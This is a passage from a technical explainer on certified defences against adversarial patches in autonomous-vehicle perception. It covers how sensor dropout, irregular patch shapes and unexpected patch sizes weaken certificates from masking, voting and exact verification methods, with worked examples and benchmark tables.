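Finally, the gap itself may cause the model to make an error, as it does with some detectors in the mirror attack. Masking defences also create gaps, which can cause errors in networks without suitable training, as the traffic-sign study found. If a mask causes a wrong prediction, the image gets no certificate, even when the sensor worked perfectly.

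### How dropout uses up the margin

The earlier ten-cell map shows how a certificate can disappear while the answer stays correct. Cells 1 to 8 each gave one unit of evidence for "stop", and cells 9 and 10 each gave one unit for "speed limit". The patch and the mask each covered two neighbouring cells.

Suppose dropout empties cells 5 to 8. Without an attack, "stop" has four units and masking removes two, so "stop" wins 2 to 0. But if a patch covers cells 1 and 2, the attacker can erase their evidence, and the mask then removes cells 3 and 4. That leaves "stop" with 0, while "speed limit" can keep 2. The table shows how the two results change as dropout empties more cells.

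| Cells that still support "stop" | Result without an attack | Worst case under attack | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 6 against 0 | 4 against 2 | yes |
| 1 to 7 | 5 against 0 | 3 against 2 | yes |
| 1 to 6 | 4 against 0 | 2 against 2 | only if ties go to "stop" |
| 1 to 4 | 2 against 0 | 0 against 2 | no |
| 1 to 3 | 1 against 0 | 0 against 2 | no |

The model still gives the correct answer after losing any five "stop" cells, but the certificate is only certain to hold after losing one. An engineer who monitored only the model's answers would not notice that the certificate had failed until long afterward.

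The pattern of the loss matters too. If dropout empties cells 2, 4, 6 and 8 instead, no patch or mask can remove more than one unit of "stop" evidence, and the worst case is a 2–2 tie rather than 0–2. If a fault halves the evidence for both classes in every cell, the worst case is 2–1 and the certificate still holds. Robust masking depends on the balance between the classes, so an even loss does less damage than one that mainly affects the correct class.

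### A certificate belongs to one recording

A stationary lidar can scan the same parked car twice and lose different returns each time. The two scans are different inputs, so each needs its own certificate.

Let x be the complete scan, D(x) the same scan after dropout, and x̂ the scan the vehicle receives, which may also contain an attack. If x̂ has a certificate, the model gives the same answer for x̂ and D(x), because they differ only inside one allowed region. The certificate extends to x only if the dropout and the attack together fit inside one allowed region. If fog has removed every return from a car, the answer "no car" may have a valid certificate even though it is wrong.

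Published certification rates avoid this problem because the test data have known labels. A vehicle on the road has no labels, so at best it can check whether its prediction is stable, and even this is difficult if the input already contains a patch.

### Certifying an input that may already be patched

To run PatchCleanser's two-mask test on the road, the vehicle would have to use the unmasked prediction instead of the correct label. If a patch has changed that prediction, the test always fails, because the mask that hides the patch restores the original label. PatchCleanser may still output the correct label, but it can't certify it.

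Zhou and colleagues designed MRCert to solve this problem by applying up to four masks at once. It chooses a label as follows:

1. If every pair of masks gives the same label as the unmasked image, output that label.
2. Otherwise, look for one mask whose label stays the same whichever two masks the defence adds. If there is one, output its label.
3. Otherwise, look for two masks whose joint label stays the same whichever two masks the defence adds. If there are two, output their label.
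4. If this fails too, output the label of the unmasked image.

Certifying a label requires one more mask than assigning it. After step 1, every combination of three masks must give the unmasked label. After step 2, the label under some mask m₁ must stay the same whichever three masks the defence adds.

The proof for the second case must cover every image, including the clean original, that differs from the received one in a single allowed region. For each such image, let m₂ be a mask that hides the region where the two differ. With m₁ and m₂ applied, the two images are identical, and both keep the certified label whichever two further masks the defence adds.

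If one of the first three steps outputs a label for the other image, that step's test includes the prediction made after the defence adds m₁ and m₂. That prediction is the certified label, so the output must be too. The defence never reaches step 4, because m₁ and m₂ pass the test in step 3 (or in step 2, if they are the same mask).

If a clean image keeps its label under every combination of four masks, the image and all its patched versions are guaranteed to receive a certificate. Zhou and colleagues call this round-trip certification. The table gives their results for clean ImageNet photographs, including those for a 2024 voting-based defence.

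| Defence | Patch width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Round-trip certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 16 pixels | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| PatchCURE | 16 pixels | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| MRCert | 16 pixels | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| Voting | 32 pixels | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| PatchCURE | 32 pixels | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| MRCert | 32 pixels | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

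Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 photographs with real patches. With 32-pixel patches, the undefended model got every image wrong. MRCert labelled 49.0% correctly and certified 24.8%. PatchCURE labelled more images correctly, 62.2%, but certified none, so only MRCert can identify some of the labels that a vehicle can rely on.

MRCert took 34 hours to certify the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image. A car at 50 km/h travels 34 metres in that time.

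Dropout remains a problem for this method because Zhou and colleagues assume that the model labels the unpatched image correctly. If the lens is dirty, the unpatched image is the dirty image without the sticker. A certificate then guarantees that the sticker hasn't changed the label, but the dirt may have changed it. Zhou and colleagues outline an extension to more patches, which could treat the dirt as one of them, but leave the formal proof and implementation to future work.

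### How much accuracy dropout costs

*Robo3D* tested 34 lidar models in 2023. The table gives the average precision of three detectors on KITTI, averaged over three severity levels for each fault.

| Detector | Clean | Wet road | Dark vehicles | Missing beams | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 66.7 | 66.7 | 54.8 | 52.2 | 45.7 | 35.8 |
| CenterPoint | 68.7 | 68.7 | 58.9 | 49.9 | 53.1 | 48.6 |
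| PointRCNN | 70.3 | 71.8 | 62.0 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 50.2 |

The wet road did not reduce the accuracy of any of the three detectors, but it changes the scan over a wide area, so a certificate calculated for the dry scan would no longer apply. The other faults reduced accuracy by 8 to 31 points. These detectors are now old, and Kong and colleagues did not test combinations of faults or detectors that also use a camera.

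Studies from 2026 fill the second gap. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, tested detectors that merge camera and lidar features in one bird's-eye-view grid. They also developed Grace-BEV, an add-on for these detectors that keeps a separate camera path and adjusts how much the model relies on it. The table gives mean average precision on nuScenes for BEVFusion, one of the detectors tested.

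| Version | Clean | Only 4 lidar beams | No lidar | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion, ordinary training | 66.9 | 41.2 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| BEVFusion, trained with sensor dropout | 56.1 | 18.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
| With Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 46.9 | 32.8 | 63.6 |

Without lidar, the ordinary fused detector found practically nothing, although all six cameras still worked. A camera-only detector scored 32.6 on the same data, so the images contained useful information that the fused detector couldn't use.

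Training accounts for much of the difference. When Zhang and colleagues trained Grace-BEV with missing cameras but never with missing lidar, it scored 67.8 on clean data and only 5.2 without lidar. The weakness was barely visible in the clean score. This is the third kind of lapse, in which the remaining input contains the evidence but the model has never learned to use it without the missing sensor.

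In *MambaFusion*, Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026) also dropped sensors at random during training. Their detector kept 67.3% of its mean average precision without lidar and 85.2% without cameras. Among partial faults, the shape of the missing region seemed to matter. Cutting holes in the scan lowered the score only from 74.9 to 74.3, but losing part of the lidar's field of view lowered it to 46.0, the worst result for any fault they tested. The faults differ in size as well as shape, so the comparison is only suggestive.

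*Perception Beyond the Visible* (Mohan, 2026) reports that models that fuse a corrupted sensor with a good one can perform worse than a model that uses the good sensor alone. In a task that labels lidar points and separates individual objects, sensor failures and calibration drift lowered the scores of leading models by 5 to 16 points. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) also describes substantial performance losses in detectors that merge camera and lidar data into one representation when either sensor's data are missing or corrupted.

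These figures are averages over faults that the researchers chose, not worst-case bounds. There are about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ ways to lose 16 of 64 beams, for instance, so a randomly chosen set is unlikely to be the most harmful one. A completely blank lidar scan has only one form, so testing it covers every case of that fault, but the score is still an average over the test scenes. According to *SARFusion* (2026), many robust fusion methods focus on predefined faults or the loss of whole sensors, so good scores on such tests may not carry over to other failures.

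### Training on missing data

The most direct remedy is to train the model on inputs with missing data. Kong and colleagues deleted lidar points at random and trained the network to give similar outputs for the full and depleted scans. In one test on labelling lidar points, this slightly raised the share of accuracy the model kept, averaged over eight faults, from 84.2% to 85.6%, and lowered accuracy on clean scans by 0.2 points.

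In *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2026) retrained detectors on equal numbers of clean and corrupted scans, with corruptions that included missing points, rain and snow. SECOND's average precision for cars in KITTI rose from 62.2 to 67.8 on corrupted scans but fell from 81.6 to 78.0 on clean ones. PointRCNN's rose by 3.7 on corrupted scans and fell by only 0.6 on clean ones.

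Training can't replace measurements that the sensor never made. On ONCE, another driving dataset, retraining raised PointRCNN's score on corrupted scans from 49.6 to 64.6 for cars within 30 metres, but only from 7.6 to 7.7 for cars beyond 50 metres. Han and colleagues suggest that too little geometric information may limit the benefit. Another detector, SECOND, gained 4.4 points at that range, so how much retraining helps also depends on the detector.

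The training method also matters. In the BEVFusion table, simply dropping sensors during training reduced clean accuracy by 10.8 points and made the detector perform worse when the lidar had only four beams. Grace-BEV avoided this by training the camera path first, then the parts that combine the sensors, and finally the whole network. For a certified defence, the training data should also include the defence's own masks, as with traffic signs. Better training can increase the number of certified inputs, but each input still has to pass the certification test.

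### Certifying the degraded input

A vehicle could calculate a new certificate for every frame. This would deal with the first two kinds of lapse, since the calculation starts from the data that remain and fails if the margin is too small. Robust masking would add little work because its test needs only one run of the network, but MRCert takes 2.4 seconds per image, which would be far too slow.

The vehicle would also need a safe response when there is no certificate. Slowing down is an obvious choice, but heavy rain could cause long slowdowns even without an attack. The dropout studies above measured accuracy, not certificates, so they don't show how often this would happen. A new certificate would still guarantee only that an attack hasn't changed the answer for the degraded data.

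### Counting lost returns as deleted points

A point budget can cover returns lost to dropout as well as an attacker's changes. In the earlier PointCert example, the budget for the complete scan was 32 added or deleted points. If dark paint causes the loss of 20 returns, the guarantee still holds as long as an attacker adds or deletes no more than 12 points. If the vehicle instead calculates a budget of 32 from the depleted scan, the complete scan gets the same label as long as the lost returns and the attacker's changes total no more than 32.

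To use a certificate against lost returns, the vehicle needs an upper limit on how many were lost. It could count the directions without a return, but these include every beam that points at the sky, so the limit would usually be far too high. The number of deletions that can be certified is also small compared with common faults. One dead beam on a VLP-16 removes up to 1,800 returns, while PointCert with 400 groups can certify at most 200 deletions. Fog and snow are harder still, because a return that moves from a car to a droplet can affect two groups instead of one.

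## Irregular shapes and the premise of a known size

Sensor dropout breaks the premise that the rest of the input is intact. Irregular shapes can break other premises. If the corrupted region is irregular, like a strip of tape or a beam of sunlight, the defender may not know how many features it can affect. An irregular object, like a cyclist or a pole, can cause a problem even when the corrupted region is an ordinary square, because too little evidence of the object may remain after the patch and the mask each remove part of it.

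### Covering a strip of tape

A certificate for a rectangle holds for every shape that fits inside it, so a defender can always draw a rectangle around an irregular region. The cost can be high. In the earlier BagNet example, with 17-pixel receptive fields and a stride of 8, a 32-pixel square reaches 36 of the 676 features. A strip of tape 10 pixels wide and 100 pixels long has almost the same area, but it reaches

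⌈(100 + 17 − 1) / 8⌉ × ⌈(10 + 17 − 1) / 8⌉ = 15 × 4 = 60

features, and only if it lies parallel to an edge of the image. If the defender doesn't know the angle, a single rectangular window has to be 15 features wide and 15 high. That makes 225 features, a third of the map.

Under robust masking, the correct class can lose two windows of evidence, one that the attacker erases and one that the defence removes. Together they cover at most 72 features (11% of the map) for the square, and at most 434 (64%) for the strip at an unknown angle.

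The defence could instead use a collection of smaller windows in different shapes, which the proof allows. If the strip is either horizontal or vertical, windows of 15 by 4 and 4 by 15 are enough, and the two losses total at most 120 features. A diagonal strip also affects only about 60 features, but the rectangle around it contains 144, so each angle needs its own slanted window. The same is true of a diagonal lidar sector on a bird's-eye-view grid. But the defence removes the strongest window in the collection, so every added shape gives it another way to remove genuine evidence.

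In the PatchGuard paper, Xiang and colleagues tested nine rectangular patches of about 2,300 pixels, from 16 by 144 to 144 by 16. They fitted the window to each rectangle, and by the window formula all nine windows contain between 63 and 80 features. One window that covered all nine rectangles would need 20 by 20 = 400 features. Certified accuracy varied only from 78.0% to 80.7% on ImageNette and from 11.7% to 15.3% on ImageNet. They conclude that the area of the patch matters more than its shape, but the experiment supports this only when the defender knows the patch's proportions. They leave a defence that doesn't need this information to future work.

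### Two patches

Two stickers can be treated as one irregular region with a gap in the middle. Xiang and colleagues discuss three ways to extend PatchGuard to this case but give no results for them.

The simplest way to handle two stickers is to use one window large enough to cover both. A sticker 16 pixels square reaches 16 features. If two of them sit in opposite corners of an area 160 pixels wide, the window has to cover 22 by 22 = 484 features, although only 32 are corrupted.

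The defence could instead remove the 32 individual features with the most evidence for each class, wherever they are. The limit on a wrong class still holds, because these features contain at least as much evidence as any 32 the attacker controls. But the correct class can lose more evidence than it would with a window. Suppose a row of ten features has one unit of evidence for "stop" at each of positions 1, 4, 7 and 10. A window of two neighbouring features can remove only one unit, while removing the two strongest features takes away two. The third option is to switch to clipping or voting.

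For object detection, Xiang and colleagues adapted ObjectSeeker, which hides half the image at a time, by combining its masks in pairs. They tested it on 200 VOC images with two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image. Certified recall was 51.7% for patches far from the object, 24.6% for patches near it and 5.1% for patches on it. With a single patch covering 1% of the image, on the full test set, the figures were 58.9%, 46.7% and 18.0%.

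The two-patch figures are not full certificates, because Xiang and colleagues checked only one in 2,500 pairs of patch positions. An image of 600 by 1,000 pixels allows more than 10¹¹ pairs. An attack at an unchecked pair could succeed against an object they counted as certified, so the true rates may be lower.

### When the patch is larger than expected

Robust masking can lose all its protection if the defender underestimates the patch size. In the earlier map of ten cells, cells 1 to 8 supported "stop", cells 9 and 10 supported "speed limit", and the defence removed two neighbouring cells per class. Suppose the patch reaches three cells instead of two. The attacker writes 100 for "speed limit" into cells 1, 2 and 3, which raises the "speed limit" total to 302 and leaves "stop" with five. The mask then removes 200 from "speed limit" and two from "stop", so "speed limit" wins by 102 to 3.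 One uncovered cell is enough because the attacker can write an arbitrarily large value into it.

Voting fails more gradually. In the example with 75 votes for "stop" and 25 for "speed limit", the defender assumed that a sticker could change up to 20 votes. If a larger sticker changed 24, "stop" would still win by 51 to 49.

If a defense masks the input image and a patch is larger than the masks were designed for, no single mask will cover the whole patch in some positions. PatchCleanser's 64-pixel masks, spaced 33 pixels apart, can cover a 32-pixel patch anywhere in the image. They completely cover a 40-pixel patch in only about 57% of positions, and an attacker can choose a position where they don't.

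Overestimating the patch's size is much safer. The table shows PatchGuard's results on CIFAR-10 for windows of different sizes, with patch sizes given as shares of the image.

| Window sized for | Clean accuracy | Certified, 0.4% patch | Certified, 2.4% patch | Certified, 6.2% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 84.5% | 63.8% | none | none |
| 2.4% | 83.9% | 58.9% | 47.3% | none |
| 4.4% | 83.5% | 56.2% | 44.7% | none |
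| 6.2% | 83.3% | 52.8% | 41.7% | 26.8% |

Sizing the window for a patch about 15 times too large lowers certified accuracy by 11 points and clean accuracy by 1.2 points. The last row also shows that one defence can certify images against several patch sizes at once. It certifies 26.8% of images against the largest patch and nearly twice as many against the smallest.

The second figure requires a tighter proof, which Xiang and colleagues supply. Let t again be a wrong class's evidence outside the patch and e the evidence that the attacker creates inside it. Of the larger windows that contain the whole patch, take the one with the most evidence, and let k be the part of its evidence that lies outside the patch. The defence removes at least e + k, so the wrong class ends up with at most

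t + e − (e + k) = t − k,

instead of t. The oversized window removes some of the wrong class's genuine evidence as well, which partly makes up for what it takes from the correct class.

### A sticker that grows as the car approaches

Certificates limit a patch's size in pixels, but a sticker has a fixed size in metres. A sticker W metres wide, d metres from the camera and facing it, is

p = fW / d

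pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. Suppose f is 1,000 and a sticker 30 centimetres wide is on the back of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall. The table assumes that the BagNet processes the image at full resolution.

| | 30 metres away | 7.5 metres away |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the sticker | 10 pixels | 40 pixels |
| Area of the sticker | 100 pixels | 1,600 pixels |
| Features the sticker can reach | 16 | 49 |
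| Features that overlap the car | 90 | 864 |
| Share of the car's features reached | 18% | 6% |

A certificate for 32-pixel patches covers this sticker until the car is 9.4 metres away. That may be enough, because a vehicle at 50 km/h needs about 16 metres to stop and has to start braking well before the sticker exceeds 32 pixels. At 16 metres, the limit allows a sticker up to 51 centimetres wide. Whether a size bound is adequate therefore depends on the largest sticker the engineers want to cover and the shortest distance at which they still need the certificate.

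In the table, a nearby sticker also does relatively less damage. As the car gets closer, it and the sticker grow in the image at the same rate, but the receptive fields stay the same size, so the sticker affects a smaller share of the car's features. The difficulty comes from using one window at all distances. A 7-by-7 window of features, large enough for the sticker at 7.5 metres, could leave only 25 of the car's 90 features at 30 metres after both losses. A 4-by-4 window would leave 58.

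Engineers could scale the window with distance, but the defence would then need a reliable distance for every place where a patch might be. A limit on the patch's size in metres also does not help very close to the camera. A leaf 3 centimetres wide on the windscreen, 30 centimetres from the lens, appears 100 pixels wide in the image.

A sticker covers more pixels as the car approaches, but this is less of a problem for a classifier that receives a cropped photograph of the sign. If the software enlarges every crop to 224 pixels wide, a 10-centimetre sticker on a 75-centimetre sign is always about 30 pixels wide, so the bound on its size in pixels depends on its share of the sign rather than the distance.

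### Thin, hollow and jointed objects

An irregular object can lose its certificate even if the patch is a square of known size. A van that appears 120 pixels wide and 120 high overlaps 17 × 17 = 289 of the BagNet's features. A 32-pixel patch and the mask can remove 72 of them, leaving three quarters. A pole of the same height but only 6 pixels wide overlaps 3 × 17 = 51 features. The patch can corrupt 18 and the mask can remove another 18, leaving 15. That count overstates the remaining evidence, since many of those features have receptive fields that contain mostly background.

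The pole's length does help. A square object with the same area, 27 pixels wide, would overlap 36 features, and the patch could reach all of them.

Hollow objects have a related problem. The box around a cyclist is large, but much of it shows the road through the wheels and frame. If a network recognises cyclists mainly by the rider's upper body, and that area is 30 pixels wide and 40 high, at most 42 features contain the decisive evidence. One patch can affect 36 of them, and the mask can remove the rest.

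When a mask hides part of a jointed vehicle, the part left visible may be large but misleading. If the mask hides the cab of an articulated lorry, for example, the rest looks like a plain box on wheels, which the detector may assign to a different class. A pedestrian behind a parked car may show only a head and shoulders, and a small patch can cover that entire visible area.

Thin objects leave even less evidence in a lidar scan. From 30 metres away, a VLP-16 gets only about three returns from a pole 3 metres tall and 10 centimetres wide.

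There appear to be no published certified rates for poles, trailers or other irregular objects. Xiang and colleagues grouped the KITTI labels into cars, pedestrians and cyclists but reported certified recall only for all three together. On VOC they compared objects by size and certified larger ones more often, especially when the patch could be on the object. Their patch covered 1% of the image, and they found that 9.7% of the objects in VOC and 47.2% of those in MS-COCO are smaller than that. The patch can completely cover a compact object this small, and no defence can then recover it from that image.

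A single average could therefore hide a serious weakness. If a test set contained 90 cars and 10 cyclists, a detector that certified half of the cars and no cyclists would have a certified recall of 45%.

### Masks that assume no shape

ObjectSeeker handles patches of unknown shape by dividing the image along the same horizontal and vertical lines for every patch. Xiang and colleagues tested patches covering 1% of the image, with aspect ratios from 16:1 to 1:16, without changing any settings. On VOC, certified recall stayed within 0.1 points for patches away from the object. For patches on the object, it ranged from 16.8% to 21.3%, compared with 18.0% for a square.

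All of these patches were rectangles aligned with the image's edges, which suits a defence that uses horizontal and vertical lines. Suppose a strip 10 pixels wide and 100 long lies across the middle of a car that appears 100 pixels wide and 60 high. If the strip is horizontal, a mask can hide it and still leave a band of the car 25 pixels high and 100 wide. If the strip is turned by 45 degrees, it spans 78 pixels in both directions. No horizontal line can separate it from any part of the car, and a vertical line leaves at most 11 pixels at one end. The defence can still be applied, but the detector would have to recognise a car from a narrow slice of its front or rear.

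The certificate depends on the patch's shape and size, even though the masks don't. The verifier has to check every region the attacker may use, and Xiang and colleagues state that certification against an attack of unknown extent is impossible. With ObjectSeeker, however, engineers can calculate certificates for many shapes and sizes without changing the deployed system, and an unexpectedly large patch doesn't automatically defeat it. When Xiang and colleagues increased the patch from 1% to 10% of the image, certified recall barely changed for patches beside the object but fell for patches on the object.

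### Verifying a sunbeam directly

A verifier can also analyse an irregular region pixel by pixel, without drawing a rectangle around it. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) does this with a tool called PREMAP2. One example is a triangular sunbeam on a stop sign in a 32-by-32-pixel image. Sunlight only adds brightness, so each pixel in the triangle may take any value from its original to white. All other pixels stay fixed.

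The method works with networks built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. It bounds each ReLU's output between two straight lines. For example, if the input z lies between −1 and 3, the upper line is ¾(z + 1), which gives 0.75 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. The method uses these lines to calculate a lower limit on how far the score for "stop" exceeds the score for each other class, as a linear function of the pixels. The label is certain to be "stop" wherever all these limits are positive.

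The first result usually covers too few patch contents because of the gaps between the lines and the true outputs. PREMAP2 then picks a ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one where the ReLU's input is negative and one where it is positive. The ReLU is exactly linear in each case, so its gap disappears. PREMAP2 repeats this until it has certified an estimated 90% or so of the patch contents that leave the label unchanged, based on sampling.

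Björklund and colleagues plot the tool's progress on the sunbeam over time but do not give the total time as a number or name the network they used. They give more detail about their tests with rectangular patches on traffic signs, in which the patches ranged from 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels and each run had a limit of ten minutes on one graphics card.

| Network | ReLUs | Runs that reached the 90% target | Average time |
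|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, three layers of 300 | 900 | 85% | 109 seconds |
| Small convolutional network | 33,664 | 70% | 204 seconds |

Each run covers one position of the patch. A 5-by-5 patch has 784 positions in such an image, so at 109 seconds per run, one image would take about a day.

Reaching the target also doesn't certify safety against an attacker, who can choose from the uncertified contents and needs only one harmful pattern. The result is more useful for natural faults, which nobody designs, but it still has to be interpreted carefully because the standard calculation treats every pixel as varying independently. Nearly all the contents it counts look like random speckle, whereas a real sunbeam brightens neighbouring pixels in a similar way. PREMAP2 can give realistic contents more weight, and Björklund and colleagues tried this with a dark photograph by favouring patches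 no brighter than the rest of the image.

### Why exact verification scales badly

Some verifiers cover every possible content and position of an occlusion. *OccRob* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) adds a few layers in front of the network to turn a position and a colour into the covered image. A solver then either finds a covered image that the network labels differently or proves that none exists, unless it runs out of time. The method also allows positions between pixels, but its correctness proof covers only rectangles.

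The networks had between 70 and 1,300 ReLUs. In one test on traffic signs, a network with 343 ReLUs was tested against 5-by-5 occlusions that could change each pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The solver found a harmful occlusion for 19 of 21 images and proved the other two safe, in an average of 169 seconds each. A sticker can change pixels by more than 0.4, so the two proofs don't cover every sticker of that size.

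Guo and colleagues state that deciding whether a harmful occlusion exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks, even if the whole occlusion has one colour. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but no known method finds one in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Their argument doesn't establish this result, because it shows only that the occlusion problem is a special case of a known NP-complete problem, and special cases can be easier. The conclusion does follow if the occluded pixels can vary independently, because an occlusion that covers the whole image can then produce any input, so the search is as general as the known problem.

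Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, study networks in which every hidden unit outputs −1 or +1. They show that verification is NP-complete if the covered pixels can vary independently, but can be done in polynomial time if those pixels all share one grey value c.

When all the pixels in an occlusion share one grey value c, each first-layer unit receives an input of the form mc + q, where m and q are fixed for a given position. This input changes sign at most once as c increases, so 300 units produce at most 300 crossing points, which split the grey values into at most 301 intervals. The network's answer is constant within each interval, so testing 601 values, one for each crossing point and interval, covers every possible grey value. For a 5-by-5 occlusion with 784 positions, that takes about 470,000 runs of the network.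 If the 25 pixels vary independently, the same 300 units can divide the possible contents into about 2 × 10³⁶ regions.

These results describe the worst case, and Goyal and Dutta prove hardness with an occlusion that covers the entire image, so verifying robustness to a particular small sticker may be much easier. Still, the results help explain why exact tools remain limited to small networks. An irregular outline doesn't by itself make verification harder, since a triangle of 25 pixels has as many unknown values as a 5-by-5 square. But if the outline is unknown, the verifier has to repeat the analysis for each possible shape or analyze one larger shape that contains them all.

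PatchGuard's window test avoids this search but may fail to certify an image whose prediction no patch could change. Enclosing the sticker in a rectangle makes such failures more likely, because the rectangle includes features that the real sticker could never reach.
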